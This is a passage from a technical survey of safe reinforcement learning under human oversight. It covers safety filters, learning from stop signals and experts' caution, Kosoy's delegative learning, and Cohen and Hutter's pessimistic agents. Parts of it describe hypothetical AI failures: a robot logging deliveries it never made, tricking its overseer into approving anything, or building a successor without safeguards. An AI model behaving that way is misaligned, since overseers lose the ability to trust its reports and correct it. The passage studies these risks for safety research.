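Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car. The first worked much like Geiger and Straehle's safety layer, using a simulator to check that the car could still stop safely after each proposed action. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The second used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with two standard learners that had no filter. The filtered learners earned at least as much reward as the standard ones. But the first filter needs a simulator and a resting state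 that designers know to be safe, and an aircraft in flight has no such state.

Other researchers build filters for failures that are hard to write down as formulas, such as spilling a drink. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a classifier marks the failure states, and the algorithm uses a world model learned from camera images to work out how to avoid them. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user mark a danger while the robot is running, by supplying an image of the state to avoid. The user doesn't need to know which actions lead to that state, because the filter computes this. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that the filter depends on the futures the learned model predicts, which may leave out a failure if the training data contain no examples of it.

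### When the learner has only the bans

The learners described so far had a reward to pursue. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study a learner that receives only an emergency stop signal. They prove that there are generally many policies that avoid stops, and some of these are useless. In one experiment, a simulated supervisor stopped a spacecraft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. A learner trained only to avoid stops kept away from the ground altogether.

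The researchers' remedy is to penalise the learner for departing from an earlier policy, which might come from imitating demonstrations. With this penalty, the learner landed successfully. When the researchers changed the stop rule so that it also forbade some of what the simulated expert did, the learner found ways to land that neither the expert nor the earlier policy had used. All the supervisors in these experiments were programs.

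### Care as a measure of danger

A person who walks around a puddle takes the same path as one who walks around a pit. Someone who sees only the path can tell that the walker would rather not step there, but not how bad stepping there would be. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, argue that ordinary demonstrations are a poor guide to catastrophes because a learner can't use them to tell catastrophic outcomes from merely undesirable ones. However, people do slow down and take more care near a catastrophe.

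Hanslope and Aitchison tested the idea on a grid of four by six cells with a cliff along one edge and a goal at the end of the cliff. On each move the player chooses a direction and a level of care c. The move goes in the chosen direction with probability

$$1-2^{-c},$$

and otherwise the player may slip in a random direction. Each extra level of care halves the chance of losing control, from 50% at level 1 to 25% at level 2 and about 0.1% at level 10. The cost of care rises by the same amount with each level.

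A simplified calculation shows why care reveals how bad a fall would be. Suppose the player is next to the cliff, a quarter of slips go over the edge, a fall costs L points and each level of care costs 1 point. Raising care from level c − 1 to level c then saves

$$\frac{L}{4}\cdot 2^{-c}$$

points on average, and is worthwhile as long as this is more than 1. The best level is 3 if a fall costs 40 points and 9 if it costs 4,000. The player might follow the same path in both cases, but a learner that sees level 9 can infer that a fall costs between 2,048 and 4,096 points.

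Hanslope and Aitchison's baseline was an existing method without levels of care. From 10,000 runs, it located the cliff and the goal but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling. Their method, with 14 levels of care, recovered the severity of the fall from 100 runs by a computer expert. It also identified the fall as severe from ten runs by a human player, although the inferred rewards varied considerably.

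These numbers don't measure how much knowing the expert's level of care reduces the data needed, because the baseline also used a different algorithm and a different model of the expert. The algorithm for the computer expert looks for rewards that maximise the gap between the best action and the next best, which may itself favour a large penalty. The one human player was an author of the paper who understood the game well. They set the level of care by holding down a key while a display showed the cost, so the learner could read care directly instead of inferring it from behaviour.

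### Reading care from ordinary movement

An expert's speed can replace an explicit danger signal. In *Leveraging Demonstrator-perceived Precision for Safe Interactive Imitation Learning of Clearance-limited Tasks*, Oh and Matsubara (2024) had four people train a robot arm that followed their hand movements. The robot treated places where people moved slowly as places that needed precision. If it was also unsure what to do there, it handed control back to the person. In one task, which was to thread a ring onto a peg with 2 mm of clearance, the better of two versions of the method succeeded on every attempt, both during and after training. A robot that considered only its own uncertainty succeeded in about 40% of attempts during training. However, the participants had practised until they succeeded consistently, and Oh and Matsubara acknowledge that someone in a hurry might move fast even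 where precision matters.

Experts can also make the opposite error and be careful out of habit. In the cliff game, an expert who always uses two levels more than necessary makes every danger look four times as bad. The learner can still rank the dangers correctly because the factor is the same everywhere. But an expert who uses level 9 everywhere tells the learner nothing about where the cliff is. Demonstrations of robot tasks can have a similar problem. Ramirez Sanchez, Evans and colleagues (2026) note in *VOLT* that experts typically demonstrate slowly and cautiously to avoid mistakes. Speeding up a whole demonstration made their robot fail more often, so some of the care was necessary. They used a vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, to identify the parts of each demonstration video that the robot could safely speed up. The resulting policies were up to 2.57 times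 as fast as ones trained on the original demonstrations, with similar success rates. The information about where care was necessary came from the vision-language model rather than from the demonstrator's pace.

*DemoSpeedup* (2025) treats a movement as precise if the demonstrated actions hardly vary, regardless of their speed. This would help with a demonstrator who is slow everywhere, but the method could also label habitual movements as precise, because they vary little too.

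Distance may also be a sign of care. For *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025) recorded seven short videos of a person moving objects safely around other objects. Their system combines the distances the person kept with a language model's estimate of the danger posed by each pair of objects, such as a cup of water and a laptop. It needs no examples of accidents. Without the language model's estimate, a person who leaves a wide gap because the table is empty would look the same as one who is worried about a spill.

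The learner can also observe the expert's care only in places the expert goes. A driver shows that the bridge is dangerous by creeping across it, but gives no such signal if they never go near it.

### Errors in danger signals

An expert may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of harmless-looking steps. Suppose a lane leads only to the rotten bridge and is too narrow to turn round in. An overseer who knows about the bridge but not the lane will let the robot drive down it and block only the last move. The robot survives, but it is stuck and earns nothing, so it loses as much reward as it would in the river. Pronovost and colleagues allow for this by excluding permitted actions that lead to states where a stop is unavoidable. The learner still has to discover which actions those are, and in the lane it would do so too late. It can't infer the danger from the expert's caution either, because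 the expert sees no reason to slow down at the entrance.

Even an expert who recognises the danger may signal too late. In *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two operators watched 100 videos of robot failures five times each and marked when they would intervene. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second, and for one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. For AI agents that use software tools, *StepSafe* (2026) trains a monitor on recorded runs and ends a run if an unsafe action passes the last step when the harm was preventable. This teaches the monitor to intervene in time, provided that somebody has identified that step correctly.

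A learned blocker can also miss dangers that a person would catch. If a blocker caught all 120 catastrophes in a test, its miss rate could still be as high as 2.5%, by the rule of three. The trained Pong learner attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 frames. At that rate it would make about 1,000 attempts in 100 million frames, and up to about 25 could get through. This estimate assumes that later attempts resemble those in the test, which was not true in Road Runner.

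People also intervene for reasons other than danger. *UniIntervene* (2026), which presents a model that learns when to take over from a robot, suggests that the main drawback of training robots under human supervision is slow, unproductive exploration rather than catastrophic failure. An intervention may therefore mean only that the robot was wasting time. A learner that treats every intervention as a ban will avoid some actions that are merely inefficient, and perhaps some that are better than the operator realises. The operator's corrections can also be poor. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), a robot that balanced imitating the corrections against pursuing its reward became faster than the human operators at inserting a USB plug. On another task it reached a stable 100% success rate, while a robot that only imitated the corrections fell to 40%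 as poor corrections accumulated.

Whether a learner can recover from false alarms depends on whether it can test them. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gave language models a one-bit warning after each dangerous action and had them write safety rules for their next attempts. In most test environments, the models behaved safely after 5 to 15 episodes. Gallego then added false warnings to half of all harmless steps. The average safety score fell by only 15%, partly because the models learned to ignore warnings that didn't recur, but in one environment it fell by 59%. The experiment didn't include missed warnings.

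These models could compare episodes because the warnings came after the action and the environment then restarted. That would not work for a trap, where the expert has to block the action before it happens. If the expert wrongly forbids a safe bridge, the robot never sees evidence against the ban, so only the expert can correct the mistake.

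## Asking the expert before taking an uncertain action

An expert who issues bans has to watch the learner, at least until a trained blocker can take over. The expert has less to do if the learner works alone and asks for help only when it isn't sure its next action is safe. The expert then acts in its place while the learner watches. Kosoy calls this *delegative reinforcement learning*. She proves that such a learner can come close to the best possible reward in an environment with traps, even if the expert's performance is mediocre.

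### What the expert has to be like

On each step, the learner either acts or delegates to the expert. After delegating, it sees the expert's action and the state that followed. It knows the reward for each state, but not how actions lead from one state to another.

Kosoy calls a suitable expert *ε-sane*. Let 𝒜⁰(s) be the set of trap-avoiding actions in state s, and 𝒜\*(s) the set of actions that are optimal for any learner that looks far enough ahead. An expert with policy π<sub>E</sub> is ε-sane if, in every state s,

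$$\pi_E(a\mid s)=0\ \text{ for every } a\notin\mathcal{A}^0(s),\qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi_E(a^*\mid s)>\varepsilon\ \text{ for some } a^*\in\mathcal{A}^*(s).$$

An ε-sane expert never enters a trap, and always has a probability of more than ε of taking an optimal action. The number ε can be small. A driver who takes the best route one day in twenty, and harmless but slower routes on the other days, is ε-sane for any ε below 0.05.

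Kosoy's earlier version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), asks much more of the expert, because only the expert can see the rewards. The learner has to work out which actions are valuable from how often the expert chooses them. Let Q(a) be the best value still attainable after action a, and V the value of the best action, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The expert must satisfy

$$\pi_E(a)\;\le\;e^{-\beta\,[V-Q(a)]}\;\max_{a'}\pi_E(a').$$

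The expert's most likely action must therefore be optimal, and the other actions must be less likely the lower their value. The number β measures how closely the expert's choices follow value. For a learner that looks about t steps ahead, the theorem requires β to grow faster than t<sup>2/3</sup>. A driver who takes a sound route B on only 5% of days doesn't meet the requirement that the most likely action be optimal, because the slower route A is the more likely choice. A learner that couldn't see the rewards would conclude that A was better.

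The earlier condition is slightly more lenient on traps, however, because it allows the expert a tiny probability of entering one. In Kosoy's example, the first of three actions leads into a trap, the second wastes a step, and the third earns a reward of 1. Suppose the learner looks 10,000 steps ahead and β is 631 (10,000<sup>0.7</sup>). Entering the trap loses nearly all the value, so its probability is at most about e<sup>−631</sup>. Wasting a step loses only 1/10,000 of the value, so the expert may do it up to 94% as often as it takes the rewarding action. Such an expert may collect only about half of the available reward. A learner that looks far enough ahead collects nearly all of it, because it can work out which action the expert prefers and always take it.

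### How the learner decides when to ask

The 2019 algorithm starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each one describes both how the environment works and how the expert behaves in it. For example, a hypothesis might hold that the bridge is rotten and that the expert never crosses it. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Give all N hypotheses equal probability.
2. At the start of each interval of T steps, pick one hypothesis at random, according to the current probabilities.
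3. On each step, find the best action under the chosen hypothesis. Take it if, under every hypothesis still on the list, the expert would take it with some positive probability. Otherwise, delegate.
4. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a delegation, the expert's action.
5. Drop any hypothesis with a probability below a threshold η, and rescale the rest.

If the learner drops the hypothesis it is following, then for the rest of the interval it takes actions that the expert might take under every remaining hypothesis. If no such action exists, it delegates to the expert.

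Picking hypotheses at random, in proportion to how likely they are, is a standard method called *posterior sampling*. The check in step 3 makes this safe. As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, the learner acts alone only if the real expert might have done the same, and a sane expert's actions never lead into traps. The learner can enter a trap only after wrongly dropping the true hypothesis, which Kosoy shows happens with probability at most η(N − 1).

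The learner can sometimes take an action without asking, even if it has never seen the expert take it. Suppose the expert has crossed the bridge going north but never going south. If the expert also sometimes crosses south in every remaining hypothesis where they cross north, the learner can cross south without asking. How far it can generalise in this way depends on its list of hypotheses.

### The two routes with an expert to ask

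Suppose the delivery robot assigns a 50% probability to each of two worlds. In world 1 the bridge is sound, and the expert takes route B on 5% of days, chosen at random. In world 2 the bridge is deadly, and the expert never takes B.

When the robot picks world 2, the best action is A. The expert takes A in both worlds, so the robot drives A without asking. When it picks world 1, the best action is B. The expert never takes B in world 2, so the robot delegates to the expert.

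If the expert then drives across the bridge, world 2 is impossible, and the robot can take B every day from then on. In world 1 this takes 20 delegations on average if the robot keeps asking. Each time the expert takes A instead, the odds on world 1 fall by 5%. After n delegations without a crossing,

$$P(\text{world 1})=\frac{0.95^{\,n}}{1+0.95^{\,n}} .$$

| Delegations without B | Probability that the bridge is sound | Chance of such a run if it is sound |
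|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 37% | 60% |
| 30 | 18% | 21% |
| 60 | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| 90 | 0.98% | 0.99% |

With a threshold of 0.01, the robot drops world 1 after 90 delegations and always chooses A from then on. If the bridge is sound, this happens about 1% of the time. The robot can't make the opposite mistake of crossing an unsound bridge in this example, because it never crosses until the expert has.

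A 1% chance of losing 0.3 a day forever is an average regret of 0.003 a day, which does not shrink over time. To reduce it, the designers have to lower the threshold as the learner looks further ahead. With a threshold of 0.001, the robot gives up only after 135 delegations, and it wrongly gives up on a sound bridge about 0.1% of the time.

The robot also delegates less often as world 1 becomes less likely, because it picks that world less often and so has less reason to ask. With ten-day intervals, the 90 delegations in the deadly world would take about 1,600 days on average.

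Dropping unlikely hypotheses lets the learner take what Kosoy calls calculated risks. Suppose inspection reports have reduced the probability of the deadly world to one in a million. Without a threshold, the robot would still ask before crossing, because under one remaining hypothesis the expert avoids the bridge. With a threshold of 0.01, the robot drops that hypothesis and crosses. This is sensible if the probabilities are right, but it means the learner's safety is not absolute.

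### How much reward it loses and how often it asks

The proof that the learner eventually stops asking relies on the learner delegating only when it can expect to learn something. Suppose the learner proposes the best action under the hypothesis it is following. Under that hypothesis, the expert takes the action with probability greater than ε. The learner delegates only if the expert never takes that action under some other hypothesis on the list. Both hypotheses have probability at least η, so the expert's choice is evidence about which is right.

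Kosoy measures the learner's uncertainty by its entropy, which is ln N for N equally likely hypotheses. For small ε, each delegation removes at least about ηε/e of this on average, where e is about 2.718. Since the learner can't remove more uncertainty than it started with,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{number of delegations}]\;\lesssim\;\frac{e\,\ln N}{\eta\,\varepsilon}.$$

For the two routes, with η = 0.01 and ε just under 0.05, the bound is about 3,800. The robot never needs more than 90, so the bound is very loose here.

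A low threshold makes the learner less likely to drop the truth but allows more delegations. Balancing these effects gives the main result. Write γ for the discount factor and |𝒜| for the number of actions, and let t̄ measure how costly a mistake can be when it doesn't lead into a trap. If γ is close enough to 1, the learner's regret in every one of the N possible worlds is at most

$$C\,\Big(N^6\,\ln N\,\big(\tfrac1\varepsilon+|\mathcal{A}|\big)(\bar t+1)\Big)^{1/4}(1-\gamma)^{1/4},$$

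where C is a constant that Kosoy doesn't calculate. Here regret is roughly an average per step, on a scale from 0 to 1. It tends to zero as γ approaches 1, so a learner that looks far enough ahead gets nearly all the reward that the best policy could get.

The bound on regret improves slowly as the learner looks further ahead. A discount factor of 0.9999 corresponds to looking about 10,000 steps ahead, and to reduce the bound by a factor of ten, the learner would have to look 10,000 times further. Over the same range, the number of delegations grows only about tenfold, so the expert has to act on a shrinking share of the steps that matter.

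The designers must choose the discount factor in advance, because the threshold and the length of the intervals depend on it. Kosoy gave the same answer to a reader who asked how a learner with some chance of entering a trap could avoid linear regret. The guarantee concerns a series of learners, each designed to look further ahead than the last, and their chance of entering a trap tends to zero. A fixed learner with a 1% chance of entering a trap would still lose a fixed amount per step on average.

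Always delegating would be safe, but it wouldn't achieve low regret. In world 1, the expert earns an average of 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.615 a day, so a robot that always delegates earns 0.285 a day less than the best policy. A robot that asks until it sees one crossing and then takes B every day loses almost nothing in the long run.

### Where the learner can beat the expert

The learner can outperform the expert by doing every day what the expert does only occasionally. Plaut and colleagues note that their own method, which aims only to match its mentor, lacks this advantage.

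The gain can be much larger if the task involves many decisions. Suppose the robot passes ten junctions on each trip, and the expert takes the best turn at each one with 10% probability, independently of the others. The expert would drive the best route about once in ten billion trips. The robot can learn the best turn at each junction separately and then drive the whole route every day, although it has probably never seen the expert do so. This is safe because a sane expert avoids traps in every state.

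But the learner can't go beyond the actions that the expert might take. Suppose there is also a world 3, in which the bridge is sound but the expert never takes B, perhaps because they have never looked at a map. The expert takes A every day in both world 2 and world 3, and driving A earns 0.6 in both, so delegating never changes the probability of world 3 relative to world 2.

If the three worlds start out equally likely and the expert never crosses, the robot drops world 1 after 77 delegations. Worlds 2 and 3 then each have a probability of 50%. Whenever the robot picks world 3, it proposes B, finds that the expert might never take B, and delegates. It learns nothing from this, so it keeps delegating in about half of all intervals forever. Asking in a different way would not help, because the two worlds look identical until somebody crosses the bridge, which leaves the robot in the same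 position as it was without an expert.

Kosoy's theorem excludes world 3 by assumption. B is the only optimal action there, but the expert has zero probability of taking it, so the expert isn't ε-sane. This makes ε-sanity a strong assumption about experts with fixed habits, even though it allows them to be suboptimal almost all the time. A designer who leaves world 3 off the list is assuming that the expert would sometimes cross if the bridge were sound. If the bridge is sound but the expert never crosses it, the robot will conclude after 90 delegations that the bridge is deadly.

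Kosoy has suggested replacing the optimal action in the definition with a "good enough" one, and comparing the learner with the best policy made up of such actions. If A is good enough, the driver without a map meets the new definition, and a robot that takes A every day has no regret by this standard, even if the bridge is sound.

Designers could also look for experts with more varied habits. If one driver in five sometimes takes the bridge, the robot could pick a driver at random each time it delegates, and would eventually see a crossing. But every driver would have to be safe in every state. Asking a single expert to experiment would help only if the expert already knew which alternatives were safe.

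### Why should such an expert exist?

A sane expert has to recognise every trap in the learner's environment. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy concedes that it is unrealistic to assume the expert effectively knows the true environment, but argues that some such assumption is unavoidable because the learner would otherwise face the Heaven or Hell problem again.

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also considers an expert who has beliefs about the environment rather than knowledge of it. If the learner treats those beliefs as well calibrated, it does nearly as well as possible, as judged by those beliefs. This is a reasonable aim for someone deciding whether to use the learner, but it doesn't protect against the expert's mistakes. For example, if the expert is convinced that a rotten bridge is sound, a robot learner may try to cross it and fall into the river.

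One critic objected that an expert may act sensibly when working alone but not in situations the learner has created. If a learner has half built a nuclear reactor, an expert who doesn't understand reactors may not know which next step is safe. Kosoy agreed that handing over a half-finished plan was a real problem, and proposed that the expert keep a diary of their reasoning, which would count as part of the environment. A sensible expert wouldn't start building a reactor without first writing an explanation that they understood. The learner does only what the expert might do, so it would have to write such an explanation too.

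The diary is an informal proposal and not part of the theorem. Kosoy has also pointed out that the learner could write down every argument for a plan and none against it, using only arguments the expert might have written. She suggests some form of debate could help with this problem.

Another critic asked whether delegation provides any safety beyond what a person could provide by reviewing every action. Kosoy replied that the current version more or less provides the same safety with fewer reviews. Delegation can therefore miss the same dangers as the reviewer. For example, the expert may let the learner build a gadget because they don't realise that the gadget can copy itself. Kosoy answered that a suitably conservative expert wouldn't build complicated things they didn't understand, so the learner wouldn't either. That seems right for a conservative expert, but it also rules out any useful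 invention that the expert can't understand.

### Catastrophes that the expert can't prevent

A sane expert must also be able to prevent any catastrophe already on its way. Suppose a dam may burst on any day until somebody opens a valve. Every day of delay risks a permanent loss, so any action that delays the opening counts as entering a trap, and an expert who ever delays isn't sane. Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, calls this requirement unrealistic for humans and says it makes the method unsuitable for preventing catastrophes, the use she ultimately has in mind.

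Her *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (2017) relaxes the condition. It divides states into dangerous ones, where a catastrophe is still possible, and safe ones, where somebody has already prevented it. In dangerous states, the expert may lose a little long-term value at each step. The learner's regret then depends on the rate of this loss and on how long the best policy would take to reach a safe state.

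In Kosoy's example, reaching safety requires entering an unknown code of n binary digits. Suppose the valve needs a 30-digit code, and the dam has about a 1 in 24 million chance of bursting at each step. The expert types and deletes digits at random, but recognises the right code when it is on the screen and then sometimes presses "enter". The expert almost always deletes a digit if the code on the screen is wrong. Finding the right code this way takes on the order of a billion steps, so the dam will almost certainly burst first.

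A learner with a shortlist of ten codes can type in each one and let the expert decide whether to press "enter". Even with dozens of delegations per code, this takes only a few thousand steps, and the chance of a burst is well below 0.1%. The expert would almost certainly have failed alone, but the learner succeeds because the expert can recognise a solution it could not find. Kosoy compares the code to a plan that an expert may approve or reject.

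Much of the learner's speed comes from the shortlist. The theorem keeps the number of hypotheses fixed as the code gets longer, so the learner always has only a few codes to try. If it had to consider all 2³⁰ codes, it would need about as long as the expert.

### When the reward or the expert becomes unreliable

A learner may also reach a state where its information is no longer reliable. The delivery robot might find that it can log deliveries it never made, or trick the expert into approving anything. Kosoy calls such states *corrupt*. Once the robot is in one, it can no longer use recorded rewards or the expert's example to tell whether it is doing well.

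In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy requires the expert to be sane only in uncorrupted states, and adds two conditions:

- No action that the expert might take in an uncorrupted state leads to a corrupt one.
- In every uncorrupted state, some nearly optimal action is certain to avoid corruption.

The algorithm needs only a small change. In each hypothesis, the designers replace all the corrupt states with a single state that has no exit and gives no reward. The learner then avoids corruption as it avoids any other trap. A robot that might otherwise log false deliveries will first delegate to the expert, see that the expert never logs them, and not log them itself. The regret bound keeps the same form.

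The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported the work, notes in *New paper* (2019) that this also covers experts who might themselves corrupt the learner. It adds that the general protection from traps extends to harmful changes the learner might make to itself. Both claims depend on the expert never taking the actions in question.

One critic doubted that this was much progress, since the learner stays safe only by never going where the expert wouldn't go. Kosoy replied that some states are not worth exploring, such as one where somebody has scrambled the expert's brain to produce high rewards. The critic's point still matters if it is unclear which states those are. Real corruption is often gradual, as when a salesperson slowly wins a customer's trust, and a real expert won't avoid all of it. Kosoy accepts that the model is extremely simplified in this respect. *Improved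 formalism for corruption in DIRL* treats corruption more generally for the version with hidden rewards.

According to *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), the agent in its more recent design is guaranteed to return control to a mentor as soon as a simply described catastrophic event first occurs, and the mentor can then shut it down. This could stop a robot that had started to falsify its log, but the handover would come too late if the event that triggered it was the bridge collapsing. The paper also warns that the agent might build a successor without the same safeguards, which the mentor might be unable to stop. Kosoy's learner would avoid building such a successor if the successor counted as a trap or a corrupt state and the expert would never build one. The Golden Handcuffs agent is an idealised design that no computer could run exactly.

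### A finite list of worlds

The guarantee holds only if the true world is on the learner's list. Suppose the bridge is safe in summer but ices over in winter, and the expert crosses it only in July. A robot that considers only worlds 1 and 2 will see one crossing and conclude that the bridge is always safe, because its list contains no world in which the bridge is safe only sometimes. It will then drive onto the ice in January. If its list also included worlds with seasonal dangers, the robot would ask again in winter.

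However, the bound on regret grows slightly faster than N<sup>3/2</sup> as the list gets longer. If each of ten junctions has two possible best turns, there are 1,024 combinations, and the N<sup>3/2</sup> factor alone makes the bound more than 11,000 times larger than for two worlds. Plaut and colleagues add that calculating the probabilities is intractable without strong assumptions, such as a finite list.

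The 2017 results extend to a countably infinite list, but with a weaker conclusion. Regret tends to zero in each world, but the results don't give a single rate that applies to all worlds. When a critic suggested that finding the right hypotheses might be the main difficulty, Kosoy replied that any highly capable system would need a rich set of world models anyway, and that these would have to include models of people. But a system could model people well enough to do its job and still be wrong about which dangers those people know of.

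The environment must also have a finite number of states. Part of the proof discards states, but only those that the learner can't reach from its starting point. A commenter on the 2017 post suspected that this step limits the result to environments in which the learner can get from any state to any other. But the robot can reach the river from the depot, so the river stays in the model even though the robot can't get back.

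Kosoy gives an example with infinitely many states in which the guarantee fails. The learner can take action *a* or *b* as many times as it likes, earning nothing, until it commits by taking action *c*. It then earns reward for as many steps as it spent preparing, at a rate equal to the fraction of its choices that were right. The right choice is *a* in one possible world and *b* in the other. In both worlds, the expert knows when to commit but chooses between *a* and *b* with equal probability.

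The expert loses only about one step's reward with each wrong choice, which is too little to count as a trap, and half of its choices are right. The expert is therefore sane in the spirit of the definition. But the learner can't tell the two worlds apart until its choices are fixed, so in at least one of them it loses at least half of the reward. This can't happen in a finite environment, because finitely many states can't record an unlimited count of past choices.

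Plaut and colleagues have another objection to the finite-state assumption, which is that a learner with enough time could ask about every state in a finite environment, whereas a learner in the real world keeps meeting new ones. They also say that Kosoy's regret bound grows with the number of states, but the bound in her theorem is given in terms of the number of hypotheses. A learner could therefore cope with very many states if a few hypotheses described them all. Plaut and colleagues' own guarantee allows infinitely many states, but their learner has to judge which states are similar.

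## Planning for the worst plausible case

Kosoy's learner needs a finite list of possible worlds and an ε-sane expert, who always has some chance of taking an optimal action. Cohen and Hutter's 2020 paper drops both requirements. Their agent can consider infinitely many worlds, but it aims only to do at least as well as the expert in the long run. For safety it relies on *pessimism*, which means choosing the policy with the best worst-case result across all the worlds it considers reasonably likely.

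### How pessimism changes the choice

The agent starts with a probability for each *world-model*, which is a complete hypothesis about what observations and rewards follow from its actions. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it ranks the models from most to least probable and keeps them, starting from the top, until their combined probability exceeds a number β between 0 and 1. Write 𝓜<sup>β</sup> for the models it keeps, and V<sub>ν</sub><sup>π</sup> for the expected discounted reward of policy π in world ν, scaled so that a steady 0.6 a day has a value of 0.6. The agent then follows the policy

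$$\pi^{\beta}\;=\;\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}}\;V_{\nu}^{\pi}.$$

Suppose the delivery robot has three models of the world. In the sound world (70% probability), route B earns 0.9 a day. In the congested world (25%), traffic on the bridge reduces this to 0.7. In the deadly world (5%), the bridge collapses at the first crossing. Route A earns 0.6 a day in all three.

| β | Worlds kept | Worst case on A | Worst case on B | Robot's choice |
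|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Sound | 0.6 | 0.9 | B |
| 0.9 | Sound, congested | 0.6 | 0.7 | B |
| 0.97 | All three | 0.6 | 0 | A |

A robot that maximised expected reward would cross, because B is worth 0.805 on average. The pessimistic robot also crosses, unless β is high enough that the deadly world counts as plausible.

A model with a probability above 1 − β always stays in the set. With β at 0.97, the robot has to plan for a 5% chance of collapse, but if an inspection reduced the chance to 2%, it would drop the deadly world and cross. Kosoy's learner takes the same kind of calculated risk, but it drops a hypothesis for good, while the pessimistic agent can bring one back if later evidence favours it. Some cut-off seems necessary, since Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments in which preparing for the worst conceivable outcome did more harm than good.

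### When the agent asks for help

A pessimistic robot that stays on route A will never find out whether the bridge is sound, so it needs the expert to show it. At each step, it decides whether to defer as follows:

1. Pick a world-model and a model of the expert at random, according to their current probabilities.
2. Calculate how much the expert would earn in that world.
3. Defer if this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, such as a number drawn evenly from between 0 and 2.
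4. Defer in any case if every policy has a worst-case value of 0.

Suppose β is 0.97 and the robot assigns a 20% chance to the expert always taking B and an 80% chance to the expert never taking it. On 14% of mornings, the robot picks the sound world and the expert who crosses. That expert would earn 0.9, which is 0.3 more than the robot's worst-case value, so the robot defers with probability 15%. With the smaller contribution from the congested world included, the robot asks on about 2.4% of mornings, or about once every six weeks. If the expert then crosses safely, the robot rules out the deadly world and takes B from then on. If the expert takes A, the robot concludes that the expert never crosses and stops asking.

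In the second case the robot still gives the deadly world a probability of 5%. It updates its beliefs about the world only from observations and rewards, and its beliefs about the expert only from the expert's actions. So when an expert avoids the bridge, the robot never counts that as evidence that the bridge is rotten. This keeps the robot from mistaking a habit for a warning, but also from taking a warning from an expert who knows the bridge is rotten.

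### Matching the expert in the long run

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the expert. Let μ be the true world, π<sub>E</sub> the expert's policy and h<sub>&lt;t</sub> everything that has happened before step t. With probability 1,

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\Big[V_{\mu}^{\pi^{\beta}}(h_{<t})-V_{\mu}^{\pi_E}(h_{<t})\Big]\;\ge\;0 .$$

Any lead the expert has over the agent shrinks to nothing. If it didn't, the agent would keep deferring with some minimum probability and keep seeing the results of the expert's actions, until all the models it still took seriously predicted those results accurately. The worst-case value of doing as the expert does would then be close to its true value. Since the agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case value, it would have to choose one at least as good.

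The probability of deferring also tends to zero, because the agent asks only when the expert might do better.

Neither result shows that the robot is protected from the river. Both compare the reward the agent and the expert would get from the current situation onwards, so, as with asymptotic optimality, a past disaster doesn't affect whether they hold. A separate theorem provides the protection.

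### Why the agent respects precedent

Let E be an event that has never happened, such as the robot crossing the bridge. Cohen and Hutter show that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes E itself. Either the expert causes E first, or it never happens. The proof imagines a doomed copy of the true world, μ<sub>E</sub>, which is identical to it until E happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. The deadly world, for example, is a doomed copy of the sound one. The argument goes as follows:

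1. Until E happens, the true world and its doomed copy predict exactly the same observations. No evidence can favour one over the other, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed.
2. The true world's probability is unlikely to fall far. The chance that it ever drops to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. The copy's probability moves in step with it, so the same holds for the copy.
3. While the copy's probability is above 1 − β, the agent has to keep the copy in its set. Any policy that causes E on the next step then has a worst-case value of 0.
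4. The agent therefore picks a policy that doesn't cause E, or defers to the expert if every policy has a worst-case value of 0.

If w(μ<sub>E</sub>) is the copy's starting probability, the result is

$$P\big(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}\big)\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)} .$$

Suppose the doomed copy starts with a probability of one in a million and 1 − β is one in a hundred million. The copy would have to lose 99% of its starting probability before the agent could ignore it, so the agent respects the precedent with at least 99% probability.

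The theorem assumes real rewards never fall below some small positive number, so a reward of exactly 0 exists only in the agent's models. The designers could arrange this by giving the robot a reward of 0.01 a day even at the bottom of the river. Without this assumption, the agent might never stop deferring.

Nobody has to tell the agent what E is. If the agent considers every world-model that a program can compute within certain limits of time and memory, those models include the doomed copy for any event that a program can recognise within slightly tighter limits. In the last section's example, the bridge ices over in winter and the expert crosses only in July, so crossing in January is unprecedented. A pessimistic enough robot would not do it unaided, even if its designers had never thought of ice.

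However, the β that the agent needs depends on the event. A more complicated event takes a longer program to recognise, so under most natural priors its doomed copy starts with a lower probability. For each event there is some β below 1 that is high enough, but no β below 1 is high enough for all of them. If the designers can't describe an event, they can't calculate the β it requires.

Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the expert act for a while before the agent takes over. By then, the true world's probability will probably have grown, along with the probabilities of its doomed copies, so a lower β is enough. This doesn't help with events the expert causes during that time. If the expert crosses thin ice once and survives, the doomed copy for that event is ruled out and the theorem no longer applies to it.

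### Outdoing an expert who flips a coin

Suppose the expert chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5, so the expert averages 0.75. Cohen and Hutter prove that, however pessimistic the agent is, it chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

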